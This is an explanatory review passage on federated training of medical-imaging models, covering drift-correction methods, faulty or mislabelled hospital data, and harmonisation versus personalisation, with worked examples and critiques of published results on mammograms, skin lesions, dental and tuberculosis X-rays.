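### FedProx: a penalty for moving away

The simplest remedy is to discourage each copy from straying. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, proposed FedProx, in which site k minimises

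Fₖ(w) + (μ/2) ‖w − wᵗ‖²

Here Fₖ is the site's ordinary loss, wᵗ is the shared model at the start of the round and ‖w − wᵗ‖² is the squared distance between the two, summed over all weights. Each local step becomes

w ← w − η (gₖ(w) + μ (w − wᵗ))

The added term pulls the copy back towards the shared model, more strongly the further the copy has moved from it. With μ = 0 and ordinary training steps, FedProx is the same as FedAvg.

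The penalty reduces the drift but does not remove it. If both sites in the two-site example train to convergence each round, FedAvg settles at 5, while the best value is 8. FedProx settles at 6.15 with μ = 1 and at 7.59 with μ = 10. But with μ = 10, each round closes only about a fifth of the remaining distance to the point where FedProx settles, compared with about two thirds with μ = 1. Li, Diao and colleagues warn that a small μ has almost no effect and a large one slows training.

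FedProx adds a little computation at each site and no network traffic. Li, Sahu and colleagues reported that it improved test accuracy over FedAvg by an average of 22 percentage points in very uneven settings. FedProx also accepts unfinished work from slow devices, which FedAvg commonly discards, so the penalty may not account for all of that gain. Slow devices are a smaller concern with a handful of hospitals than with thousands of phones.

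### SCAFFOLD: a correction for each site's bias

SCAFFOLD estimates the direction in which each site tends to pull the model and subtracts it. Every site stores a correction cₖ, an estimate of its own slope, and the server keeps the average c. A local step is

w ← w − η (gₖ(w) − cₖ + c)

If the estimates are good, gₖ − cₖ is close to zero and the site moves in the direction c, roughly as a pooled step would. In the two-site example at w = 8, the slopes are +8 and −8, which average to 0. The corrected slope is 0 at both sites, so neither moves, however many steps it takes. Unlike FedProx, SCAFFOLD can therefore stay at the best shared model. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) defines the ideal correction as the one that makes each site's corrected slope zero at that model.

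After K local steps from wᵗ to w, the site updates its correction:

cₖ ← cₖ − c + (wᵗ − w) / (Kη)

This equals the average slope on the site's own images during the round, so the site doesn't have to calculate any extra slopes. A site can instead make an extra pass through its images to measure the slope at wᵗ, which takes more computation but can be more stable. The site then sends the server the changes in its weights and its correction.

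Karimireddy and colleagues tested the methods on handwritten characters, using a simple classifier and 100 simulated sites, 20 of which took part in each round. The table shows the number of rounds needed to reach 50% accuracy. For the "unlike" rows, they sorted the images by category before dividing them among the sites, so most sites saw few categories. For the "alike" rows, they shuffled the images before dividing them.

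| Method | 1 epoch per round | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, sites alike | 83 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| SCAFFOLD, sites alike | 60 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| FedAvg, sites unlike | 258 | 428 | 711 | over 1,000 |
| SCAFFOLD, sites unlike | 77 | 152 | 286 | 266 |

More local training reduced the number of rounds needed when the sites were alike. When the sites differed, it increased the number FedAvg needed, as the derivation predicts, and had the same effect on SCAFFOLD, but to a far smaller degree. FedProx took more than 1,000 rounds on unlike sites in every case, although Karimireddy and colleagues fixed μ at 1 and note that tuning it might help. With a small neural network and unlike sites, SCAFFOLD had only a slight advantage over FedAvg, reaching 80.1% accuracy after 1,000 rounds compared with 78.7%.

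SCAFFOLD doubles the network traffic and requires each site to keep its correction from one round to the next, which is easier for a hospital than for a phone that takes part once a month. More seriously, the correction assumes plain gradient steps, whereas many medical networks train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each weight's step. *OmniMed-FL* (2026) adapted SCAFFOLD to AdamW on a clinical diagnosis task with five very unequal sites, and the adapted version had an F1 score of 0.070, compared with 0.662 for FedAvg and 0.737 for FedProx. With only two runs of each, the gap between FedAvg and FedProx is too small to show which is better. The study attributes the low SCAFFOLD score to its adaptation, so the result doesn't show how the original method would perform.

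Li, Diao and colleagues compared FedAvg, FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedNova on nine collections of images and tables. FedNova divides each site's change by the number of steps it took, so that sites with many steps do not dominate. No method was best in every case. Under quantity skew, where sites hold different amounts of data, neither SCAFFOLD nor FedNova was the best on any collection. All four methods did worst when each site had data from only one category.

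Settings such as the learning rate can matter more than the training method. In *Beyond Fixed Rounds*, accuracy on a blood-cell task under label skew rose from 15.0% to 69.4% and then 97.8% as the local learning rate fell. A hospital group that tries a new method before tuning the learning rate may be solving the wrong problem.

### Forgetting inside a round

Forgetting also happens in parallel training, when sites train their copies of the model between averaging steps. *Learning Critically* (2025) measures it on everyday photographs by comparing the shared model's accuracy on an evenly mixed test set with the average accuracy of the sites' copies after local training. Lower accuracy in the copies means that local training caused forgetting.

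Arya, Ayromlou and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Impression for Learning with Distributed Heterogeneous Data*, studied the same effect on medical images by repeatedly testing each site's copy on the other sites' data during local training. With FedAvg, this accuracy dropped sharply. The next averaging step restores part of the lost accuracy, which is why the shared model's scores alone, such as Sheller and colleagues' scores on the first hospital's brain scans, look steady.

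Their remedy, FedImpress, gives every site artificial images that stand in for the other hospitals' data. A round runs as follows:

1. The server averages the sites' copies as in FedAvg.
2. It takes a small batch of starting images, which can be random noise or public pictures, and labels each with the shared model's own prediction.
3. It holds the model fixed and changes the pixels until the model classifies the images confidently. A further condition keeps the slope of the loss for the model's final classification layers close to zero, so that training on these images would leave those layers about as they are.
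4. Every site receives the images along with the shared model, and trains on them and its own patients together.

The local loss is L_local + β L_global, where L_global is the error on the artificial images and β is its weight. Like LwF's old predictions, the images are meant to reduce forgetting, but they also cover cases that the site may never see. They are made using only the shared model and public pictures, so a hospital can learn nothing from them about other patients that it could not extract from the model itself. This is much safer than exchanging codes of real photographs, as sites do in generative replay.

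Arya and colleagues tested the method on BloodMNIST, a set of small blood-cell images in eight classes, divided among eight simulated sites. The parameter α controls the label skew. At α = 0.005, nearly every site had a single class, and one site had only 11 images. The retinal task was to detect glaucoma in photographs from real centres, which differ in equipment as well as in their share of patients. The table gives percentage accuracy with five local epochs per round.

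| Method | Blood cells, α = 0.01 | Blood cells, α = 0.005 | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 83.1 | 39.0 | 55.7 |
| FedProx | 82.8 | 35.1 | 68.2 |
| FedCurv | 68.5 | 26.2 | 79.9 |
| VHL | 84.9 | 50.3 | 80.8 |
| FedImpress, from random noise | 83.9 | 52.6 | 78.1 |
| FedImpress, from everyday photographs | 84.1 | 60.2 | 81.5 |
| FedImpress, from medical images | 94.2 | 70.2 | 80.6 |

FedCurv penalizes changes to the weights in order to prevent forgetting. VHL gives all sites the same artificial images throughout training, which do not come from the shared model. FedProx did worse than FedAvg under the strongest skew, probably because the weights at a site with only one class have to change a lot for the model to learn anything, and FedProx's penalty prevents this.

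The largest gains depended on good starting images. For blood cells, the medical starting images were an unlabeled tenth of the same collection, so the sites in effect had public images from the same source as their patients' images. When it started from noise instead, FedImpress beat FedAvg by less than a point at α = 0.01 and by about 14 points at α = 0.005. On the retinal photographs, VHL did as well as FedImpress.

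The retinal test was also tiny. Each of the three training sites had 82 images, and the fourth centre supplied the unlabelled ones. Arya and colleagues gave single accuracy figures with no measure of variation, and differences of a point or two mean little. They also gave no pooled baseline, so we cannot tell how much accuracy was still lost to label skew after the remedy.

### Five methods on mammograms

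Lachemi, Merati and Mahmoudi (2026), in *Federated Learning for Breast Cancer Classification*, compared FedAvg, FedProx, FedNova, SCAFFOLD and FedDyn, another method that penalises divergence from the shared model. Five simulated hospitals classified mammograms as benign or malignant with MobileNetV2, a small network designed for weak computers. The researchers set up five configurations, each meant to be harder than the last:

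- **Configuration 1.** Every site had 500 benign and 500 malignant images from one collection.
- **Configuration 2.** The malignant share ranged from none at one site to half at another.
- **Configuration 3.** The sites drew on different collections. One site had 90% malignant images and the others mostly benign ones.
- **Configuration 4.** Benign images dominated everywhere, with only 293 malignant ones among 7,560.
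- **Configuration 5.** The same as configuration 4, but each site's images also had their own distortions, such as blur, rotation or altered contrast.

The table gives recall, the share of malignant images that the model found.

| Method | Config. 1 | Config. 2 | Config. 3 | Config. 4 | Config. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.392 | 0.000 |
| FedProx | 0.968 | 1.000 | 0.773 | 0.567 | 0.604 |
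| FedNova | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.030 | 0.392 | 0.000 |
| FedDyn | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.591 | 0.823 | 0.024 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.000 |

In the last configuration, FedAvg called every image benign. It missed every cancer but was still 96.1% accurate, because only 3.9% of the images were malignant. The five methods differed in accuracy by just over two points, so accuracy alone would have hidden this failure. Lachemi and colleagues rightly insist on recall for this reason, and they recommend FedProx as the most robust method.

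The comparison between the methods is much less reliable than that lesson. In every configuration, the right and wrong answers add up to the full collection, for example 5,000 images in the balanced one, although the researchers say they kept only 20% of the images for testing. The scores therefore seem to include images that the sites trained on.

The paper's formulas also make the methods more alike than they really are. Its FedNova formula weights each site by its number of steps, whereas the real method divides by it. With equal epochs and batch sizes, steps are proportional to images, so this is equivalent to FedAvg, and in configuration 4 the two made identical numbers of errors. The FedDyn formula has the same kind of penalty as FedProx. The SCAFFOLD formula applies the corrections at the server, after local training. There they sum to zero across the sites, which leaves an equally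 weighted average that does nothing to reduce drift. If the code follows the formulas, the study compared different weightings of an average and two versions of the FedProx penalty.

The sites also trained for 100 epochs per round in all but the balanced configuration. For the largest site in configuration 3, that is nearly 9,000 steps between averages. FedAvg drifts most, and a penalty helps most, when sites train this long between averages. The results are reasonable evidence that FedAvg fails when very different hospitals train for that long on their own, but little evidence of how it would perform with one epoch per round, as in the study by Qu and colleagues.

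### Six skin clinics with several kinds of skew

Hospitals differ in several ways at once, whereas controlled experiments change one thing at a time. *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* (Leclercq, Bougleux and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of skin lesions from six centres with all three skews. The largest centre had 12,413 images and the smallest had 437. One diagnosis made up 94% of the images at centre 2, and centre 5 had only three of the eight diagnoses.

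Every site started from a network pretrained on everyday photographs. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. Leclercq and colleagues scored each site's copy after its local training, so the figures show the accuracy each site would get.

| Centre | Images | Trained alone | FedAvg | Own alignment modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,413 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 76.5 |
| 2 | 3,954 | 75.5 | 55.9 | 71.9 |
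| 3 | 3,359 | 70.7 | 67.1 | 64.4 |
| 4 | 2,258 | 70.2 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| 5 | 814 | 64.2 | 23.6 | 63.6 |
| 6 | 437 | 35.7 | 55.6 | 62.6 |
| Mean, weighted by images | | 75.6 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| Mean, centres equal | | 66.1 | 56.6 | 67.5 |

With FedAvg, only the smallest centre gained from taking part. Centre 5 scored below the 33% it would have got by giving every patient the same one of its three diagnoses. Weighting the results by number of images hides much of this, because centre 1 has more than half the images and did about as well as when it trained alone.

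The last column shows a form of personalisation that Leclercq and colleagues devised. Each centre keeps its own small modules inside the network, which shift the signals from its images towards a common distribution before they reach the shared layers. The centres train these modules and the shared layers in separate rounds. The method adds only 1.7% to the network traffic, and it restored centre 5's performance and improved centre 6's a good deal. But centre 1 would lose almost four points by joining, and the other centres need its images more than it needs theirs.

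## Dental X-rays with added noise and altered labels

The six skin clinics differed in their patients and cameras. A site's data may also be faulty because its X-ray machine works badly or its staff label carelessly. Nobody else can check the images, since they never leave the site. Rubak, Naveed and colleagues deliberately corrupted the data of one simulated dental clinic and measured the effect on a model that it trained with four others (*Impact of Labeling Inaccuracy and Image Noise on Tooth Segmentation*, 2025).

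### Five sites, one of them faulty

The collection held 2,066 panoramic X-rays, which show all the teeth and both jaws in one picture, from three Chinese hospitals and three dental clinics. Four dentists had traced the teeth. Rubak and colleagues kept 206 X-rays for testing and randomly divided the rest among five sites, giving each 331 for training and 41 for validation. The X-rays came from several makers' machines, but the random division spread these evenly, so the sites had similar data until the researchers corrupted the data at one of them.

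The network was an Attention U-Net, a U-Net with added gates that multiply each part of the signal by a number between 0 and 1 to reduce the influence of regions without teeth. Every model trained for 50 epochs. In parallel training, these were split into five rounds of ten epochs, with about 830 steps between averages. That much local training can cause client drift, but only if the sites differ.

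The researchers corrupted data only at site 0. To imitate hasty tracing, they widened the tooth outlines by a random amount, about one to five pixels, and gave each X-ray a 10% chance of losing one tooth from its labels. In a separate experiment, they left the labels alone and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 25 to the images, the same strength that Huang and colleagues used in their serial-training test. They exaggerated both faults to get a measurable effect. In a last experiment, they left out site 0.

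The table gives the median Dice score on the test X-rays, with the average distance in pixels between the predicted and reference outlines in brackets. A smaller distance is better.

| Condition | Site 0 alone | Pooled | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered data | 0.9389 (1.57) | 0.9471 (1.37) | 0.9489 (1.33) |
| Altered labels at site 0 | 0.9300 (2.11) | 0.9418 (1.76) | 0.9488 (1.46) |
| Noisy images at site 0 | 0.9318 (1.77) | 0.9479 (1.36) | 0.9485 (1.31) |
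| Site 0 left out | – | 0.9455 (1.39) | 0.9479 (1.33) |

Altered labels hardly changed the parallel model's Dice score but moved its outlines 10% further from the reference. The pooled model worsened more on both measures. Noisy images did not clearly harm the shared models. Sites 1 to 4, training alone on clean data, scored between 0.9356 and 0.9403, so the parallel model did better than any of them even when one site contributed faulty data.

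Parallel training slightly outperformed pooled training in every row, which is weak evidence that it is better. Rubak and colleagues report one model per condition, and their significance tests compare two finished models across the test X-rays, so the tests cannot show whether a second training run would have reversed a gap of 0.002.

### Noisy images and wrong labels

Let f(x) be the network's output for image x, y the correct label and ℓ the loss. A site with noisy images minimises the average of ℓ(f(x + ε), y), where ε is the noise. A site with wrong labels minimises the average of ℓ(f(x), ỹ), where ỹ is the altered label.

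The noisy site still teaches the right answer, only for a harder picture. If the noise is weak, with standard deviation σ, its average loss is roughly

ℓ(f(x), y) + (σ²/2) · (sum over pixels of the curvature of ℓ)

The second term is large when small changes to single pixels raise the loss sharply, so minimising it makes the network less sensitive to fine detail. Developers often add noise to training images for this reason. Rubak and colleagues likewise suspect that the noise had "some sort of generalizing effect". The model trained on Site 0 alone did worse because it trained only on noisy X-rays and was tested on clean ones. The shared model also trained on clean X-rays from the other four sites.

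Wrong labels ask for an answer that contradicts the other sites. Consider a pixel two pixels outside a tooth. Three of the four widths that the researchers used would cover it, so about 75% of site 0's labels for such pixels say "tooth", and a network that trains there alone will include them. Across all five sites the share is a fifth of that, 15%, and the best answer is to leave them out. (This holds exactly for losses that reward accurate probabilities. The study used a loss based on the Dice score, which behaves a little differently.)

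In FedAvg, label errors reach the shared model through site 0's weights. If the altered labels move site 0's copy by Δ from where correct labels would have taken it, the server's average moves by (n₀/n)Δ, here a fifth of Δ, and in the next round training at the clean sites pulls the model back. The results roughly fit this: altered labels reduced accuracy by 0.55 pixels for the model trained on site 0 alone and by 0.13 pixels for the parallel model, a little under a quarter as much. Pooled training lost 0.39 pixels, which this reasoning does not predict and which may be partly due to chance in a single run.

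A larger faulty site would do more harm, since FedAvg weights sites by dataset size and does not account for label quality. *FedA3I* (2023) proposes also weighting sites by annotation quality, so that a hospital that consistently outlines too widely or too narrowly does not dominate.

### How closely added noise resembles a different scanner

Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently without altering the average brightness, contrast or geometry, so a network can remove much of it by averaging neighbouring pixels. Averaging does not help with the systematic differences between real X-ray machines, such as contrast, exposure and distortion, which affect whole regions. The result shows that grainy images at one site in five are harmless when the sites are otherwise identical, but it is weak evidence about five clinics with five makes of machine. Qu and colleagues grouped brain scans by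 their actual manufacturers and judged such differences a serious obstacle.

### Spotting the faulty site and leaving it out

Under both kinds of corruption, site 0's training loss fell more slowly than the other sites' and levelled off higher, but its validation loss looked normal. Rubak and colleagues suggest batch normalisation may explain the difference, since it adjusts to noisy batches during training and stays fixed during validation, but they leave the question open.

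They propose that a server flag any site whose training loss exceeds the group's median by a set margin and leave that site out of the average. They did not choose a value for the margin or count false alarms, and they knew beforehand which site was faulty.

Correctly identifying a problem site does not settle whether to exclude it. The training loss would have been enough to identify site 0 both when its labels were altered and when its images were noisy. With altered labels, leaving the site out reduced the outlines' distance from the reference from 1.46 to 1.33 pixels but slightly lowered the Dice score. With noisy images, leaving it out made both measures slightly worse, because the group lost a fifth of its X-rays with no offsetting benefit.

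The alarm may also miss a site that makes the same labelling mistake every time. If a dentist always traces teeth two pixels too wide, the site's copy of the model can learn that habit, and its training loss may fall as low as any other site's. Consistent errors still make a model less accurate. In *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning*, Büttner, Schneider and colleagues (2023) trained a network to find hardened plaque on X-rays using marking boxes that were consistently too small, and it did significantly worse on accurately labelled test images.

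### Eight dentists as eight sites

A second dental study had real differences between labellers. In *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular Canal*, Rubak, Haghighat and colleagues (2026) trained networks to judge whether the root of a lower wisdom tooth overlaps the canal that carries the nerve of the lower jaw. Extracting the tooth can injure this nerve. Eight dentists each labelled between 613 and 793 images, for a total of 5,416, and each dentist's set became a site. The images came from five public collections, and each dentist's set came from only one of them. The journal version calls this a simulated multi-centre setting.

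A ResNet-34, pretrained on everyday photographs, trained on the task for ten epochs, which parallel training split into five rounds of two epochs each. On 545 test images, the area under the ROC curve was 0.831 for pooled training, 0.757 for parallel training and between 0.619 and 0.734 for the eight single-site models. Parallel training scored significantly higher than seven of the single-site models and significantly lower than pooled training.

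The tooth-outlining study found no such gap, probably because its sites were random fifths of one collection. In the third-molar study, the sites differed in image source, labeller and share of overlaps, and the network had only one label per image, as in the retinal studies. The models also showed signs of overfitting, as training loss fell quickly while validation loss fluctuated and often rose.

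Site 0 again differed from the other sites, with a lower loss and higher validation accuracy. Only 12% of its images showed an overlap, against 34% to 41% elsewhere. The model trained only on its data correctly classified 97% of the test images without an overlap but found only 12.5% of the overlaps. Rubak and colleagues attribute this to an unusual mix of cases. They think faulty labelling is unlikely, because the site's dentist had agreed well with the others on 50 images that all eight labelled.

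Sites 0 to 3 all used images from the collection behind the tooth-outlining study, but one dentist found overlaps in 12% of images, while the other three found them in 36% to 41%. If the researchers divided the collection at random, chance cannot explain this gap, and that dentist probably applied a stricter standard. The researchers do not describe how they divided it, but they note that the line between no overlap and a slight one was often ambiguous.

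### Telling bad labels from unusual patients

A hospital can have a high average loss even when its labels are correct, so a check based on loss can mistake it for one with wrong labels. *FedNoRo* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cancer hospital in a group where most patients are healthy. The shared model is trained on few cancers and does badly on them, which raises that hospital's loss.

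Suppose the typical loss is 1.0 on a malignant image and 0.1 on a healthy one. A cancer hospital with 80% malignant images averages 0.82, and a general hospital with 5% averages 0.145. If a second general hospital has bad labels that double its loss on both kinds of image, it averages 0.29, and a server that compares only averages will wrongly flag the cancer hospital. Comparing the losses separately for each diagnosis shows that the cancer hospital's are typical and the second general hospital's are doubled.

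*FedNoRo* does this in five steps:

1. The sites train a first model with FedAvg, adjusting each site's outputs for its own mix of diagnoses.
2. Each site sends the server its average loss for each diagnosis.
3. Where a site has no patients with a diagnosis, the server fills the gap with the lowest loss any site has for it.
4. The server rescales the losses for each diagnosis to run from 0 to 1, so that difficult diagnoses do not dominate.
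5. It sorts the sites into two groups with a Gaussian mixture model, which fits two bell-shaped clusters to the data, and treats the group with higher losses as faulty.

Sites with faulty data still take part in training, but they learn partly from the shared model's predictions, and the server adjusts the average to limit their influence.

The method assumes that X-rays of patients with the same diagnosis look alike at every hospital. A hospital with a different scanner may have a high loss on every diagnosis even if all its labels are correct, as site 0 did in the noisy-image experiment.

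Judging single labels by their loss has the same problem. *FedRG* (2026) notes that images from rare classes tend to have a high loss whether or not their labels are right, and *Learning Cautiously in Federated Learning with Noisy and Heterogeneous Clients* (2023) shows that the test works in a common class but fails in a rare one. *FedGSCA* (Ye, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) lets hospitals share summaries of their loss distributions, which helps a small site judge its own images but still relies on loss.

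A server can learn more by combining signals, and Rubak and colleagues suggest also tracking the size of each site's updates and how closely their directions agree with other sites'. The most direct check on labelling is to have everyone label the same small set of shareable images, as their eight dentists did. The patients and scanners are then the same for everyone, so any disagreement comes from the labellers. The dentist with the lowest agreement was at site 3, which also had the weakest single-site model. However, the check used only fifty images, and site 0's dentist passed it.

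### Weighting each label by its reliability

Leaving out a site discards its correct labels along with the wrong ones. Peng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Second Opinion for Every Label*, instead estimate how likely each label is to be correct. Their method, FedSO, works as follows:

1. Each site splits its images into halves A and B, keeping all slices from one patient together.
2. The sites train two networks with FedAvg, one on all the A halves and one on all the B halves. These are the teachers.
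3. Each teacher classifies the images it did not train on, because a network that has trained on a wrong label may have memorised it.
4. Each site compares these predictions with its own labels. It estimates how common each diagnosis is there, π, and a table T of its labelling habits, where T(j|c) is how often it writes j when the truth is c. Both stay at the site.
5. The site calculates a trust score for every label.
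6. The sites train the final network with FedAvg on all the images, multiplying each image's loss by its trust score relative to the average score.

For an image with the label j, the score is

trust = L(j) π(j) T(j|j) / Σ_c L(c) π(c) T(j|c)

where L(c) is the teacher's probability for diagnosis c divided by its average probability for c.

Suppose there are five equally common diagnoses, a site mislabels 40% of its images, and the teacher gives the written diagnosis, j, a probability of 20%. If the site spreads its errors evenly over the other four diagnoses, the probability T(j|c) that it writes j when the true diagnosis is c is 0.1, and the trust score is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.6. If the site instead always writes j when it mislabels one particular diagnosis, and the teacher puts the remaining 80% on that diagnosis, the score is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32) = 0.27. The same image with the same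 label counts more than twice as much in the first case.

Peng and colleagues tested FedSO on CT scans of bleeding inside the skull, sorted into five classes, with 20 simulated sites and 40% of the labels at each site changed at random. Average recall over the five classes was 49.3%, compared with 26.7% for FedAvg and 43.1% for FedRG, the best of 15 competing methods. Guessing would give 20%. Peng and colleagues report no score for training on correct labels, so the recall still lost to the altered labels is unknown. FedSO's teacher models add 120 rounds of communication, although 40 were enough on everyday photographs.

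Like *FedNoRo*, FedSO assumes that each diagnosis looks the same at every site, so differences between scanners could cause errors. FedSO is also vulnerable to labelling mistakes that many sites share. On photographs with real human labelling errors, the teacher models reproduced about 13% of the wrong labels they had not trained on, compared with 5% or less for artificial errors.

### Errors that people actually make

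Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise*, trained models on six collections of medical images without adding artificial errors to the labels. In these collections, several experts had outlined the same structures differently or software had drawn the outlines. They tested the models against a consensus or an expert's outline.

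On chest CT scans, label errors did more harm when they were concentrated at a few sites. FedAvg scored a Dice of 0.564 with clean labels, 0.567 when half the labels at every site were unreliable, and 0.526 when two of the four sites had only unreliable labels, although those two sites held 29% of the images. The effect was smaller on micro-CT scans of mouse tumours and reversed on breast MRI scans.

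Bujotzek and colleagues tried four alternatives to FedAvg, and none was reliably better. FedSelect, which picks the images and sites that seem most useful during training, ranked first overall, but only some of its gains over FedAvg were statistically significant. The quality-weighted average from *FedA3I* ranked last, and on five of the six collections it scored below FedAvg whether or not the labels were clean.

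## Tuberculosis X-rays: an average score that concealed failure at two sites

A good overall score can hide a hospital where the shared model does no better than chance. *When to Adapt?* (Shiranthika and Saeedi, 2026) used parallel training on six medical-imaging tasks, including spotting tuberculosis on chest X-rays. On that task, FedAvg had a kappa of 0.7763 on the test images from all four sites together, but a kappa of zero at two of the sites.

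Shiranthika and Saeedi compared two ways of coping with differences between sites. Harmonisation alters the images so that they look alike across sites, and all sites then train one shared model. Personalisation leaves the images unchanged and lets each site keep its own version of part or all of the model. Three of the six tasks were to outline colon polyps, skin lesions and breast tumours, and the other three were to classify chest X-rays, brain tumours and breast tumours. Each task had four sites, each with its own images. The paper counts 18 methods, though its results list ten for harmonisation and nine for personalisation.

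### What the pooled score left out

Cohen's kappa is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of images on which the model and the labels agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A model that gives every image the same answer scores 0, no matter how many it gets right.

Only certain values of kappa are possible on a small test set, so we can estimate the number of errors from the published scores. For example, a kappa of 0.9883 on 300 images means one error, with about 51 images in the rarer class. The error counts below are estimated this way, and for the two kappas of zero they assume that the model gave every image the same answer.

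| Site | Test images | FedAvg, kappa | FedAvg, errors | Trained alone, kappa | Trained alone, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 65 | 0 | about 32 | 0.8462 | 5 |
| Montgomery County | 13 | 0 | 5 to 8 | 0.6486 | 2 |
| TBX11K (public collection) | 160 | 0.8500 | 12 | 0.9750 | 2 |
| Pakistan | 300 | 0.9883 | 1 | 0.9883 | 1 |

FedAvg thus made about 50 errors on 538 images, an accuracy of 91%. Depending on which answer the model gave at Shenzhen and Montgomery, the pooled kappa works out to between 0.76 and 0.80, consistent with the reported 0.7763. Shenzhen and Montgomery supplied only 14% of the test images, so even total failure there could not lower the pooled score much. Failure at Montgomery alone would have lowered the pooled kappa by only 0.02 or 0.03.

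The unweighted mean of the four kappas is 0.46 for FedAvg and 0.86 for the models the sites trained alone. No site did better with FedAvg than with its own model.

One model could handle the X-rays from all four sites. Pooled training scored 0.8768, 0.6486, 0.9875 and 0.9881, about the same as training a separate model at each site, so the loss came from keeping the data apart during joint training. Shiranthika and Saeedi do not diagnose the cause. Shenzhen and Montgomery may have suffered because they held only 15% of the images between them and so had little weight in the average. Batch normalisation may also have contributed. Their DenseNet uses it, and it caused trouble for Qu and colleagues when sites had different mixes of diagnoses. Judging by the scores, the mixes differed here too, with tuberculosis in about half of TBX11K's test images and a split of roughly five to one in the Pakistani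 set.

### Making the images look alike

At the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, the radiologist Merel Huisman said that up to 7% of patients fall into a different risk category depending on the scanner's maker (AuntMinnieEurope, *Making data speak the same language*). Harmonisation is meant to remove differences between scanners before the images reach the network.

Histogram matching is the simplest method. It gives every image the same distribution of brightness as a reference image:

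1. For each brightness level x in the image, calculate F(x), the share of pixels at or below that level.
2. Find the brightness level in the reference image with the same share of pixels at or below it.
3. Replace x with that level.

If a pixel is brighter than 70% of its image, and 70% of the reference's pixels are darker than 140, the pixel becomes 140. Dark areas stay darker than bright ones, which preserves shapes. The method assumes that every image should have the same proportions of dark and bright, but disease can change them. Tuberculosis can turn dark lung white on an X-ray, and matching to a healthy reference would darken it again. Shiranthika and Saeedi tried both a single representative image and an average of many images as the reference. The single image comes from a real patient and has to be sent to every other site.

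CycleGAN learns the alteration instead. It trains two networks, G, which turns images from site A into the style of site B, and H, which does the reverse. Two further networks, called discriminators, try to tell converted images from real ones, and G and H train to fool them. An additional loss term keeps the anatomy in place:

‖H(G(a)) − a‖ + ‖G(H(b)) − b‖

An image a converted to B's style and back should come out unchanged, as should an image b converted to A's style and back. No patient needs scans at both sites. But if tuberculosis is more common at B, G can fool the discriminator by adding signs of disease to healthy lungs, and the round-trip term doesn't prevent this if H can remove those signs again. Ordinary CycleGAN training also needs both sites' images in one place, and Shiranthika and Saeedi do not describe how hospitals would avoid that.

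AdaIN (adaptive instance normalisation) works on the signals inside a network. An encoder turns the image into many maps of features, and for each map x the method applies

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a map, and y is the matching map from an image in the target style. A decoder then turns the result back into an image. A site needs only two numbers per map from the target style, far less than a whole image.

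All three methods need someone to pick the target. *FeTTL* (2026) instead learns a common template together with the medical task. Its experiments on microscope slides and retinal photographs indicate that learning the two jointly is important.

### Giving each site its own version

Fine-tuning is the simplest form of personalisation. After parallel training, each site trains the shared model a little further on its own images and keeps the result. The model may forget what it learned from other hospitals' images, but that does no harm if each hospital uses only its own version. Sites with few images risk overfitting.

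FedBN keeps only the batch normalisation layers local. After normalising a signal x, such a layer rescales it with two learned weights, γ and β:

γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are again the mean and standard deviation. In each round, a site trains the whole network but sends the server everything except these four sets of numbers. It then inserts the averaged weights around its own normalisation layers.

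FedBN suits acquisition skew better than label skew because each hospital subtracts its own mean from the signals inside the network. Suppose a signal averages 60 on one hospital's scanner and 40 on another's, with the same spread. Subtracting each hospital's mean gives the shared layers matching signals, much as histogram matching roughly aligns the images themselves. Now suppose the scanners are identical, but the signal rises with tuberculosis and one hospital has far more cases. Subtracting each hospital's mean then removes part of the evidence of disease.

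Ditto gives each site a complete second model. The sites train a shared model w as in FedAvg, and each site k also trains a personal model v that minimises

Fₖ(v) + (λ/2) ‖v − w‖²

where Fₖ is the site's ordinary loss. The penalty has the same form as FedProx's, but the server never averages the personal models. With λ = 0 a site trains alone, and with a very large λ it gets the shared model.

In the two-site example from the start, the best shared value was 8, with a loss of 32 at site A and 8 at site B. If the shared model is at 8 and λ = 1, A's personal model settles at 4, with a loss of 8, and B's settles at 9.6, with a loss of 0.32. Both sites do better than with the shared model, though in this toy example they would do better still by training alone, because neither has anything to learn from the other. A real hospital has too few images to train well alone, and the pull towards w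 brings in what the shared model learned from other hospitals' patients.

### Appearance and structure

Shiranthika and Saeedi conclude that harmonisation works better when sites differ mainly in how images look, as with chest X-rays, and that personalisation works better when they differ in structure, as with the shapes and viewpoints of colon polyps. When the differences are small, they found little difference between the two methods. To test this, the table gives each method's average score over the four sites, weighted equally.

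| Method | Tuberculosis, kappa | Polyps, Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Each site alone | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Pooled | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| FedAvg | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Histogram matching, one reference | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Histogram matching, average reference | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| CycleGAN | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| AdaIN | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| FedBN | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Ditto | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Ditto, a personalisation method, performed best on tuberculosis, but no personalisation or harmonisation method beat separate training on average. Three harmonisation methods (AdaIN, CycleGAN and histogram matching with an average reference) partly corrected the failures at two sites, raising Shenzhen's kappa from 0 to about 0.5 and Montgomery's to between 0.50 and 0.84. The other seven left Shenzhen at about 0.25 or below. But AdaIN lowered kappa from 0.9883 to 0.8606 at the Pakistani site, which had the most images.

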